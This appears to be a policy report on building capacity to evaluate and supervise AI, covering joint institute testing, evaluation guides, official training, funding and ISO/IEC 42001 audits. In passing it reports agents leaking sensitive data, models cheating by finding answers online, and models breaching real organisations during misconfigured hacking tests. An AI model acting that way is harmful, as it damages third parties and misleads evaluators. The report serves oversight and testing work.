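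### What people learn from running a test together

People who run a test together learn that details matter by having to agree on them and seeing what happens when they get one wrong, rather than only hearing it from an instructor.

Shared code is the first practical benefit. UK AISI suggested code that converts different companies' model formats into the standard form used by Inspect, its testing software. The three institutes in the hacking strand could then all run the US institute's version of the Cybench tasks without building everything themselves. In the other strand, Singapore sent its partners scoring guides with built-in calculators so everyone computed pass rates the same way.

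Participants also learned which test settings justify their cost. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. For these two models, an institute could have halved the number of attempts and learned nearly as much. The baseline allowed each model up to three billion tokens across the 119 challenges, so avoiding unnecessary attempts can save a small institute a meaningful amount of money. A more capable model might make good use of a higher token limit, so Seah and colleagues recommend checking the settings on a comparable model first.

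Testers probably learn the most from reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The instructions for one hacking challenge referred agents to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another challenge, both models failed all ten attempts because the testing environment could not reach a file on the internet, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. In a table of scores, these failures would look like weaknesses in the models. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

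The transcripts also showed that the two models failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. Model E rarely gave up, but it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in more than half of all its attempts. A larger budget would therefore probably not help Model E.

The organisers also improved their methods between exercises. In the third, they used two automatic judges instead of one, and they kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet because participants in the second exercise had warned that the verdicts could influence human scorers. This approach resembles the group problem solving that produced the largest median gain in the Rowe review of health workers, but nobody has measured the skills of the institutes' staff before and after the exercises.

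However, dividing the work has a drawback, because the institutes that ran the hacking tests practised a different skill from those that only analysed the results. Kenya's staff wrote tasks, scored outputs and studied transcripts, but in the third exercise Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU ran the main tests. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, which gave them practice that scoring alone would not.

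### The February 2026 consensus and the shared tools

In February 2026 the network published the practices on which its members agree. The NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announcement from the US standards agency presents them as practices for automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight:

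- decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it;
- describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its usual one;
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
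- state the uncertainty and make the test realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

An official who has never run a test could use this list to write questions for a developer. But it contains no pass marks, and members could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. They also did not settle what evaluators should prioritise when short of time and money, which is the question that matters most to a new institute.

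The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026 for outside evaluators who are starting with existing tests. It advises them to divide a benchmark's questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, for example, an evaluator could explore the model's behaviour on five, adjust the prompts and settings on 145, and keep the last 50 for the final score. If the evaluator also adjusted the prompts on those 50, the score would reflect those particular questions too closely.

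This protection makes scores less precise. With 50 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with seven for all 200 questions. The guide presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark may reasonably choose a different split.

The guide also covers faults that are easy to miss. Companies that host a model may serve a compressed version or limit how much text it can read, so two institutes testing nominally the same model can get different scores. Evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's and investigate any large difference. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and check a sample of automatic grades against human judgement.

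The guide does not cover several harder tests, including attempts to break safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. A beginner who masters the guide will therefore not be ready to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also refers readers elsewhere for guidance on agents, a topic the network plans to address next.

Members can share their software more easily than their judgement. Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are both open source and include many public benchmarks. They send the questions to a model, handle errors and keep logs. UK AISI also developed HiBayES, a statistical tool that estimates how much of a result comes from the model, the task or a setting. Users still have to pay for computing and for people who can interpret the logs. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises working out which decision a test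 could change, then starting with a cheap version to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

### Signs that newer institutes can work alone

The best evidence comes from Singapore and South Korea, which tested agents together without Britain or the United States. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, published in January 2026, presents the first results. The two institutes gave agents 12 ordinary jobs, such as customer support, and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data when nobody was attacking them. They used the same scenarios but built separate testing systems, according to Singapore AISI's fuller report (2026). Building a separate system demands more skill than scoring another institute's run, and also helps check whether a result depends on one team's software.

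The agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, according to a summary that accompanies Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). A test that scored only the finished task would not have detected the mishandling.

South Korea's institute made quick progress after opening in November 2024, but the country already had strong AI researchers and a large technology industry. Singapore had helped to lead the network's testing from the start. Their success therefore does not show that the same exercises would prepare a ministry with two specialists. There is no comparable public record of Kenya running an evaluation alone, or of a fourth network-wide exercise in which it could have taken a larger part.

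Funding varies widely even among the wealthy members. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, while Britain's had about £66 million a year in 2025, more than ten times as much annually. For the second exercise, Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A poorer country could similarly start with a university team, as long as someone in government can commission the work and understand the results.

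Lack of access to unreleased models is another limit. The first two exercises and the hacking strand of the third used models that were already public. Testing public models builds skill, but a regulator that wants to prevent harm needs to test a model before its release. The US and British institutes did this together for Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, by agreement with the companies, and EU law lets the AI Office request access for an evaluation. Membership of the network gives an institute neither such an agreement nor such a legal power, so Kenya, for example, could train excellent evaluators and still have to wait for a model's public release.

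### A small club and the countries outside it

Keeping the network small has helped it move quickly. It completed three exercises in eight months, each on a harder subject than the last. Its members could settle details, such as which parts of a computer program to translate, that would be hard to settle in a meeting of 190 governments. Members also need to trust one another, because some test material could help an attacker. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive data on chemical, biological and cyber risks.

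Even if every EU country counts as represented, the network covers only 35 of the UN's 193 members. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are outside it, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Neither the safeguard tests of February 2025 nor the agent tests of July 2025 covered Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese or Bengali, each of which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Canada's institute handled Farsi and Singapore's handled Hindi, so the network can find language skills without admitting more countries, but the testing experience then stays with Canada and Singapore.

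Governments outside the network can download its software and guide, and they can rely on its members' results, much as small medicines regulators use foreign assessments. They would still need someone who can notice if the testers never tried the model in the local language. UN bodies and regional groups such as ASEAN reach more countries, and in May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit private AI testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Neither gives officials practice in reading test transcripts.

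The network could offer that practice without admitting more members. Scoring test results in a language requires fluent speakers, a good scoring guide and regular discussion with other scorers, but no access to secret models. Most of the fraud and leakage tasks were already public, so secrecy is a poor reason to exclude a team from Brazil or Nigeria from similar exercises.

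## Training and regional programmes for officials

Most officials learn about AI from courses that last between a few hours and a week, and few will ever test a model alongside a foreign AI safety institute. Some courses teach officials to use AI in their own ministry, others to write a national strategy, and only a few to supervise the companies that develop AI. Sponsors call all of these courses capacity-building, but only the last kind prepares officials to question a developer's test results.

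### Courses on using AI

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and Oxford University's business school offer civil servants a free 12-hour online course. According to *Equipping policymakers for the AI-Era*, from the UK National Commission for UNESCO, the course opened in English and Spanish, with French, Portuguese and Arabic to follow. UNESCO developed it with an alliance of more than 50 organisations that train public servants. These organisations can make the course part of ordinary civil-service training.

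Other programmes teach policy. eTrade for all's *Data governance for inclusive digital & AI futures* describes a 12-hour online course on designing rules for data, which ITU, UNDP and UNESCO ran in March 2026. The United Nations University (UNU) AI network trains public servants and contributed to Cambodia's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. Singapore shares its digital experience through a long-running technical cooperation programme and a forum for small states (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Singapore, 2025). Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for that forum in 2024. For those planning a new course, BMZ Digital.Global's *AI Policymakers Training Handbook* (2024) covers the choice of speakers, the curriculum and the format.

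Officials who use AI need different training from those who supervise its developers. A course on using AI may teach an official not to paste a citizen's medical file into a public chatbot. A supervisor has to find out whether the chatbot's developer keeps such files, who can read them and what happened after any past leaks. Every civil servant should learn safe use, but a small country may need only ten people who can supervise a developer.

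### UNESCO and the Dutch regulator

One of the few programmes on supervising AI is a joint project of UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI). The EU funds the project, whose main purpose is to prepare national authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act. RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) describes a plan for UNESCO to survey how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervise AI, write case studies, collect good practice and organise training.

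RDI now offers ten publications from the project, including a training toolkit for supervisors, a map of the steps to comply with the AI Act, and two collections of teaching cases. One case study concerns an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits. Cases like this let officials practise on a realistic problem, but a benefits algorithm performs one narrow task, so officials still need other training to judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a power grid.

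UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) grew out of a meeting of regulators and researchers in Paris in May 2025. Three of its eight chapters are about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new system under a regulator's supervision. Officials in a sandbox can see how a real product fails and ask its engineers why, but companies usually volunteer for sandboxes, so officials get little practice with firms that do not want to answer. UNESCO invited to the meeting a speaker from a pilot project for EU testing facilities, which suggests that the organisers saw sandboxes and technical testing as complementary.

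In the same volume, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that aviation and nuclear power offer limited lessons for AI. Engineers can specify an aircraft's parts and trace why one failed, whereas an AI system's behaviour emerges from training and depends on how people use it. He therefore wants authorities to monitor behaviour continuously instead of checking compliance at intervals. A new authority would start by naming the people responsible for oversight and building a library of past cases. A larger one would add a monitoring unit and a network of outside experts, and the most advanced would monitor AI systems in real time.

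Zandermann's point about the technology is sound, but it applies less to ICAO's audits of national regulators, because aviation and AI authorities both need access to records, qualified staff and the willingness to impose penalties. A poor country could also afford his first step, but not real-time monitoring, because that requires a steady supply of data that a small regulator may be unable to make foreign companies provide.

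UNESCO covers more technical material in a podcast, *Hands-On AI Supervision*. Its six episodes total just over three hours and discuss subjects such as benchmarks, gaps in measurement, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It is a convenient introduction for officials who have no travel budget.

UNESCO also launched the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities in June 2025 so that regulators could learn from each other. Luxembourg's data protection authority announced its election as co-chair in January 2026 (CNPD, 2026). At the network's first high-level meeting, in Paris, members were still reviewing its terms of reference, membership and resources, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The UNESCO network is open to many more countries than the ten-member testing network. Several of its authorities could get useful practice by working on the same case separately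 and then comparing their decisions.

### The week-long course in Geneva

ITU held a course called "AI Governance in Practice" in Geneva in October 2025, also with EU funding. It had 33 participants from 31 countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, according to *Capacity Development for Digital Transformation* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The syllabus published by ITU Academy, ITU's training arm, totals 44 hours. Participants first took two two-hour online sessions and had to score at least 70% on the quizzes.

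The first day in Geneva covered the life cycle of an AI system and the points at which an authority could check it. Participants studied bias, opacity and risk on the second day, and cybersecurity, data and safety on the third. On the fourth day, they applied the EU's AI Act to high-risk systems and simulated a disagreement between regulators in different countries. On the last day, they drew up five-year plans for AI governance in their own country or institution and reviewed each other's work.

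The table compares the syllabus with the four tasks that a regulator must be able to perform.

| Task | Related parts of the syllabus | Not listed in the syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| Read a developer's safety report critically | Sources of bias, opaque models, designing transparency audits | Finding what a developer's test measured and missed |
| Commission or check a test | Designing a regulatory sandbox for one sector | Running a model test, choosing a tester, reading transcripts |
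| Investigate an incident | Diagnosing breaches and misuse in scenarios, designing reporting duties | Requesting and examining a company's logs |
| Restrict or suspend a system and defend the decision | Applying the AI Act, presenting and justifying a governance model | Making a decision that a company contests |

The course is closest to an official's job when participants work on incidents, diagnosing what went wrong and recommending safeguards. The rest mostly prepares them to design an oversight system rather than work in one. The course also covers a lot of material quickly. The second online session included attacks on models, data protection, national AI laws and the roles of international organisations in two hours.

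This breadth suits an official who has to draft a country's first AI policy. For working inspectors, ITU could replace some of it with practice. For example, instead of pitching ideas for environmentally friendly AI policy, as participants did on the second day, inspectors could spend an afternoon looking for errors planted in a safety report. That would teach them a skill they are less likely to learn at home.

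Group work and simulations made up 60% of the grade in Geneva, and the five-year plan and a final reflection the other 40%. These grades measure learning, but a plan that one official helps write during a course has no budget, and the official's minister may never read it. ITU could find out much more by checking a year later how many plans had funding, a responsible office and a minister's approval.

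ITU repeated the course in Bangkok in late 2025 with a similar grading scheme, according to ITU Academy. For the 2026 course in Geneva, ITU Academy raised the pass mark for the preparatory modules to 80%, and ITU again offered 30 places. The number of places is another limit, because ITU would need seven courses of this size to train one person from every UN member country, and a regulator needs more than one person to run it.

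ITU pays for accommodation and meals, but participants or their employers have to pay for travel. A return flight to Geneva can be a serious expense for a small ministry, so the course may miss some of the countries ITU most wants to reach. Participants must also be fluent in English.

### Regional programmes in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Regional programmes can reduce travel costs and use examples common to neighbouring countries. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders endorsed an AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had promoted the idea and offered to host the secretariat. Leaders' endorsement does not by itself provide staff or a yearly budget. A good early sign would be officials from Laos and Cambodia testing a model in Lao and Khmer, with help from Singapore's more experienced institute.

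ASEAN members also discuss training with China. Officials from all 11 members attended a ministerial roundtable on AI in Nanning in September 2026 (VietnamPlus, 2026). Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, proposed joint research, shared methods for assessing risk, exchanges of experts, and training for developers, managers and users. He also wanted testing to account for local languages and cultures. These proposals relate more closely to supervising AI than most courses for officials do, although Vietnam has yet to turn them into a programme with China and its neighbours.

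Many African governments are at an earlier stage. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, most of which are in Africa, the figure was 84%. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, whose first-phase priorities include governance, national strategies and skills.

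Gabon shows how international help can lead to small but real changes in a country's institutions. It completed UNESCO's AI readiness assessment in 2024, then set up a national technical committee and began work on a strategy. In March 2026 UNESCO invited Gabonese authorities to join its network of supervisors. SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a UNESCO article republished by a university in Shanghai, notes that Gabon would be the network's first French-speaking African member. Nine months after its launch, the network therefore still had no members from French-speaking Africa, a large part of the continent.

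Latin American governments have concentrated on agreeing on common principles. Ministers and senior officials met in Santiago in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF, and adopted a declaration on ethical AI. A second meeting in Montevideo in 2024 produced a regional roadmap. Brazil's data protection authority has more practical experience to share. One of its officials wrote the UNESCO volume's chapter on how sandboxes can help public bodies learn to supervise AI. Neighbours with similar laws could send staff to observe a Brazilian sandbox, and Spanish speakers would probably find Portuguese easier than the English of the Geneva course.

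### What China and the United States offer

China has made capacity-building a central part of its AI diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with 143 co-sponsors, according to Lingua Sinica, a site run by the China Media Project. China followed it with a ten-point action plan in five areas:

- connecting AI and digital infrastructure;
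- cooperation on developing and applying models;
- training specialists and improving public AI literacy;
- building datasets and governing data security;
- keeping AI safe and controllable.

The plan covers the safety of AI systems alongside several kinds of help in building and using them. China also promised ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. China and Zambia co-chair a group of 80 countries that holds seminars on AI capacity-building (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

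In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Its members include Vietnam. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, also names Russia, Belarus and Serbia as members. Two months before the signing, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still considered the organisation's functions and operations unclear. A permanent organisation could provide the regular follow-up and stable teaching staff that short seminars lack, but its members will have to decide whether to pay for them.

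The United States links its help more directly to exports. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to security measures and applications. In February 2026 the government announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, its overseas volunteer agency. Tech Corps volunteers are to help partner countries use American AI.

This help may be valuable to a clinic or school that has bought a system and cannot make it work. A volunteer can also teach staff to set access permissions and recognise errors. But the programme succeeds when a country adopts American products, and a regulator must sometimes delay or reject them, so the ministry would need to get training for regulators from someone else.

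### The UN dialogue and the proposed fund

Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and others. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

These priorities are compatible, since training someone to investigate AI incidents serves both. But governments may also have meant help with building data centres or using AI in schools, and funding that would leave less money for supervision. The submissions were voluntary, so the ranking may not represent all UN members.

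Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By contrast, a 2024 UN report had found that 118 countries were not part of any major AI governance initiative, as UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* notes. The co-chairs called for building capacity, "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next session will take place in New York in May 2027.

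Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the assumption that poorer countries' main problem is too little AI. In their view, talk of a capacity gap can distract from who profits when a risky technology spreads. They want the UN to give regulators practical tools, such as disclosure requirements, procurement standards and ways to report incidents. Their criticism is fair when applied to programmes that treat more AI as success in itself, but weaker when applied to training in supervision, which could help a ministry decide not to buy a system.

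Funding is the obvious obstacle. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres later set a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, so ministries cannot use the fund to hire staff until donors have committed the money and agreed how to spend it. Guterres has also called for more public investment in AI, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

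If $3 billion were divided equally among the 118 countries outside the major initiatives, each would get about $25 million, roughly two thirds of what Canada gave its AI safety institute for five years. A country that spent it all on supervision could pay a capable team for many years. But the UN's financing report also lists computing power, energy, datasets, models and general skills among the needs. If a tenth of the money went to supervision, each country would have about $2.5 million for it.

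The report divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a strategy, a national AI centre, the ability to reuse existing models, and a minimum of computing, data and skills. Higher tiers require legal frameworks that deal with risks and human rights, but none specifically requires the ability to test a model or investigate an incident. A fund that measured progress by these tiers could therefore move a country up the scale without improving how that country supervises developers. Adding a few practical tests of supervision would correct this at little cost.

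### Who might run and pay for training

In September 2026, the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They wanted governments and regional bodies to ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

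A body with these powers could also train national regulators, as the IAEA and OPCW do. Its inspectors would know which mistakes regulators make, and its instructors would have definite standards to teach. However, the call for access to expertise leaves open who would pay for the teachers. Supporters could begin training before a treaty is agreed. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission all signed the statement and belong to the testing network, so they could open their next joint exercise to officials from other countries.

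The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, which makes a universal programme harder. A new body would need cooperation from American and Chinese developers to give trainees access to unreleased models.

A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar proposal at the UN, calling for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Common testing standards would help with training even if the institution were never created, because regional centres in Africa and Asia could then use the same exercises and recognise each other's graduates.

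The United States opposes central governance of AI by international bodies, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN in September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the American government was absent from the dialogue's launch that month, and Aneja and Gupta also note its absence from Geneva. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, and its departure will remove about 8% of the organisation's budget. UNESCO's project with the Dutch has EU funding and may not be directly affected, but UNESCO will have less of its own money to continue such work when a grant ends.

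For now, the UN's existing agencies are the most likely organisers. According to ITU, it and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat of the first dialogue. Both already run courses and have contacts in almost every country, but they have few staff who test frontier models. The AI safety institutes have those staff but contacts in few countries. It would be sensible for UN agencies to recruit participants and translate materials while the institutes set and supervise the practical exercises.

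### Does training buy influence?

Sponsors rarely teach from a neutral position. Officials who learn about AI through one country's law may copy that law, and those who train on its companies' software may find it easier to buy more. They also get to know the sponsor's diplomats, who will later want support in negotiations. Critics often make this charge against China. One contributor to a CEIAS discussion called WAICO an organisation "built to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace links China's support for UN talks on AI to its belief that it can increasingly control the UN.

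Sponsors other than China also have interests. The Geneva course included an exercise on the EU's AI Act, and the EU ambassador praised the law in his opening speech. The OPCW's workshop in Shanghai used China's rules as its main example of AI governance. American programmes promote American products, and at the UN dialogue's launch Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, stressed the role of private investment in closing capacity gaps. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it benefits when governments decide they need more of them.

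Governments that accept help have their own reasons. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks observers may be wrong to treat WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms, because Chinese officials also emphasise development and cooperation on innovation. Vietnam joined WAICO but also has its own AI law, and in Nanning its minister spoke of sharing its legal experience as well as learning from others. The Next Web (2026) argues that poorer countries were not consulted on the G7's plan for "trusted partners" in AI and cannot afford the leading companies' subscriptions. Some of them may have no alternative to Chinese training.

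It is difficult to show that a course changed a country's policy. Governments that already agree with a sponsor are more likely to accept its invitation, so their later votes may reflect views they held before. The risk of sponsor influence also depends on the subject. A lecture on how best to design an AI law leaves a lot of room for persuasion. Training in how to find faults in test transcripts leaves less, because officials can use the skill on an AI model from any country, including the sponsor's.

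Organisers can limit a sponsor's influence by having trainees test models from at least two countries and compare several laws, and by publishing the teaching materials so that outsiders can look for bias. The participants' own governments should choose who attends. It would be much harder to accuse a sponsor of buying influence if a Chinese programme let officials look for weaknesses in a Chinese model, or an American one let them recommend against buying an American product.

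Rivalry between the United States and China can bring countries more offers of help, but accepting them takes officials away from their work. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that could leave countries with competing invitations. A ministry with two AI specialists could send them to Geneva, Nanning and several other meetings in one year and have nobody left to supervise AI at home. It would do better to identify a task it cannot yet perform and accept the offer that includes practice in it.

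## Accreditation and certification in AI

A regulator with ten trained officials still cannot inspect every developer. Private auditors and test laboratories can do part of the work, but the regulator then needs a reason to trust their reports. Accreditation provides that reason in many older fields, including the African medical laboratories that worked towards it in steps. Several countries have now extended accreditation to AI.

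### From mutual recognition down to the developer

Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to buy a chatbot from a company in Toronto. The bank cannot inspect the company, so it asks for a certificate. A certifier, usually a private firm, has audited the company and issued one. Canada's national accreditation body has assessed the certifier, partly by watching its auditors work, and can withdraw the certifier's accreditation if the auditors do their job badly.

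The bank may know nothing about Canada's accreditation body either, so accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Assessors from other countries check whether a body meets the international standard for accreditation. If it passes, it can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

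Separate international organisations ran the arrangements for laboratories and certifiers until 1 January 2026, when a single body registered in New Zealand replaced both (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026)). Regional groups, including one for Africa, still organise the evaluations. The arrangement does not oblige regulators to accept foreign certificates, so governments that want to use it have to refer to it in their own laws.

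Each organisation in the chain has its own standard.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assessing certifiers and laboratories competently and impartially |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors' skills, conflicts of interest, the time and steps an audit needs |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Test laboratories | Sound methods, competent staff, suitable equipment, known uncertainty |
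| ISO/IEC 17024 | Organisations that certify individuals | Fair and valid examinations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | How the organisation manages the risks of AI |

The laboratory standard is the most relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations. It requires a laboratory to show that its method works, estimate its uncertainty and compare its results with those of other laboratories. The AI safety institutes had difficulty with all three in their joint tests. Accreditation covers only the tests it names, so a laboratory could be accredited to measure the accuracy of face recognition but not to measure a model's hacking ability.

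Individuals can now earn certificates in AI too. TRECCERT, a company that examines auditors, has American accreditation for its certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems, and claims to be the first in the world to have it. The certificate is evidence that someone knows how to audit an organisation, but not that they can evaluate an AI model.

Accreditation bodies have moved quickly on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify organisations against it. By that September, Canada had accredited its first certifier and had more applicants waiting, according to IAF (2025), the former international forum for accreditation. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* explains that Singapore used the final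 draft of the rules to open its programme. UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* reports that Britain has finished its pilot and is taking applications.

### What a 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and regular checks that an organisation uses to control its AI risks. India's accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers using a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which includes the rules for auditing these systems.

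The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the "statement of applicability", which sets out the controls the organisation has chosen to apply, and report on whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and examine records to find out whether people do what the documents require. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two and a fuller audit before it expires.

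A developer's policy might require staff to test every new model for hacking ability, and a senior manager to approve the release of any model that scores above 60%. At stage 1, the auditors would confirm that the policy exists and fits the company's own risk assessment. At stage 2, they might choose three of the past year's 12 releases and ask for the test results, dates and approvals. If staff ran one of the tests after the release, or an approval was missing, the auditors would record a "nonconformity". The certifier must see that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before granting the certificate. If it cannot verify the correction within six months, it must repeat stage 2.

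An audit that found no problems would still leave a lot unknown. If staff had skipped the test for one of the 12 releases, an auditor who checked three at random would miss that release 75% of the time. The rules require auditors to warn the client that they have seen only a sample.

A bigger problem is that the auditors check whether staff followed the 60% rule, not whether 60% is a safe limit or whether the test can reveal what the model can do. They must confirm that the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, but the company writes that assessment itself. The company may also release a much more capable model the week after the auditors leave, and they might not return for a year.

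Few auditors could judge the test anyway. NABCB's checklist requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. They must also have practised on at least three audits or for ten days. The checklist doesn't require them to have run a dangerous-capability evaluation. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can count information security audits in place of AI audits, because few people have yet led an AI audit.

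A company can also refuse to show auditors confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and call off the audit if it can't. This rule is reasonable, but the certifier loses a fee each time it calls off an audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, so a developer can advertise a certified management system but not a certified model. The general rules for certifiers also state that the audit is not a check of legal compliance. A certificate is still useful evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. An investigator will need those records after an incident.

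Certifying the model itself would give the public more of the information it wants. ISO/IEC 17065 covers organizations that certify products, and ISO notes that certification schemes for AI products can incorporate the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. But a product certifier needs a threshold for passing, and governments have not agreed on one for dangerous capabilities.

### When the tests themselves caused harm

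In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. Two of the three disclosures involved the same contractor.

Developers test for hacking ability to protect the public, but these tests endangered organisations that had not agreed to take part. An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 could examine how a developer chooses and supervises its contractors. It would be less likely to find that a particular test environment was connected to outside networks, because auditors mostly see policies, contracts and records.

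Accrediting the tester would be a more direct check. Assessors could watch a trial run, confirm that someone had authorised every target, and ask staff without warning to stop the test. They could also place a harmless decoy outside the permitted area and see whether anyone noticed when a model touched it. A laboratory can measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still let the model damage other people's computers. ISO/IEC 17025 is mainly about whether results are valid, so it would need additions to cover this risk.

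The case for accreditation is stronger when several developers hire the same contractor, because one inspection can catch a faulty arrangement that puts all of them at risk. An accreditation body could also suspend the contractor publicly, which would warn its other clients before they found the problem themselves.

Accreditation might not have prevented these failures, though, because assessors visit only occasionally and an engineer can change a test environment in minutes. The three disclosures also do not show how common such failures are, since a company with poor monitoring may never notice its own. Developers therefore still need to check the boundaries of every test a contractor runs for them, whether or not the contractor is accredited.

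### Laws that create a market for auditors

Most companies pay for an audit only if a customer or a law requires one. Several governments have begun to create that demand.

| Measure | What it introduces | Main date | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for state-designated "independent verification organisations" | 1 January 2028 | The state agency and the organisations it designates |
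| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | Anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers |
| EU AI Act | Outside assessment of some high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of those systems |
| White House accord | An outside auditor for each signatory | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody, legally |

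Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Auditors check whether a developer has followed the state's rules on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. They also assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements. An earlier text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

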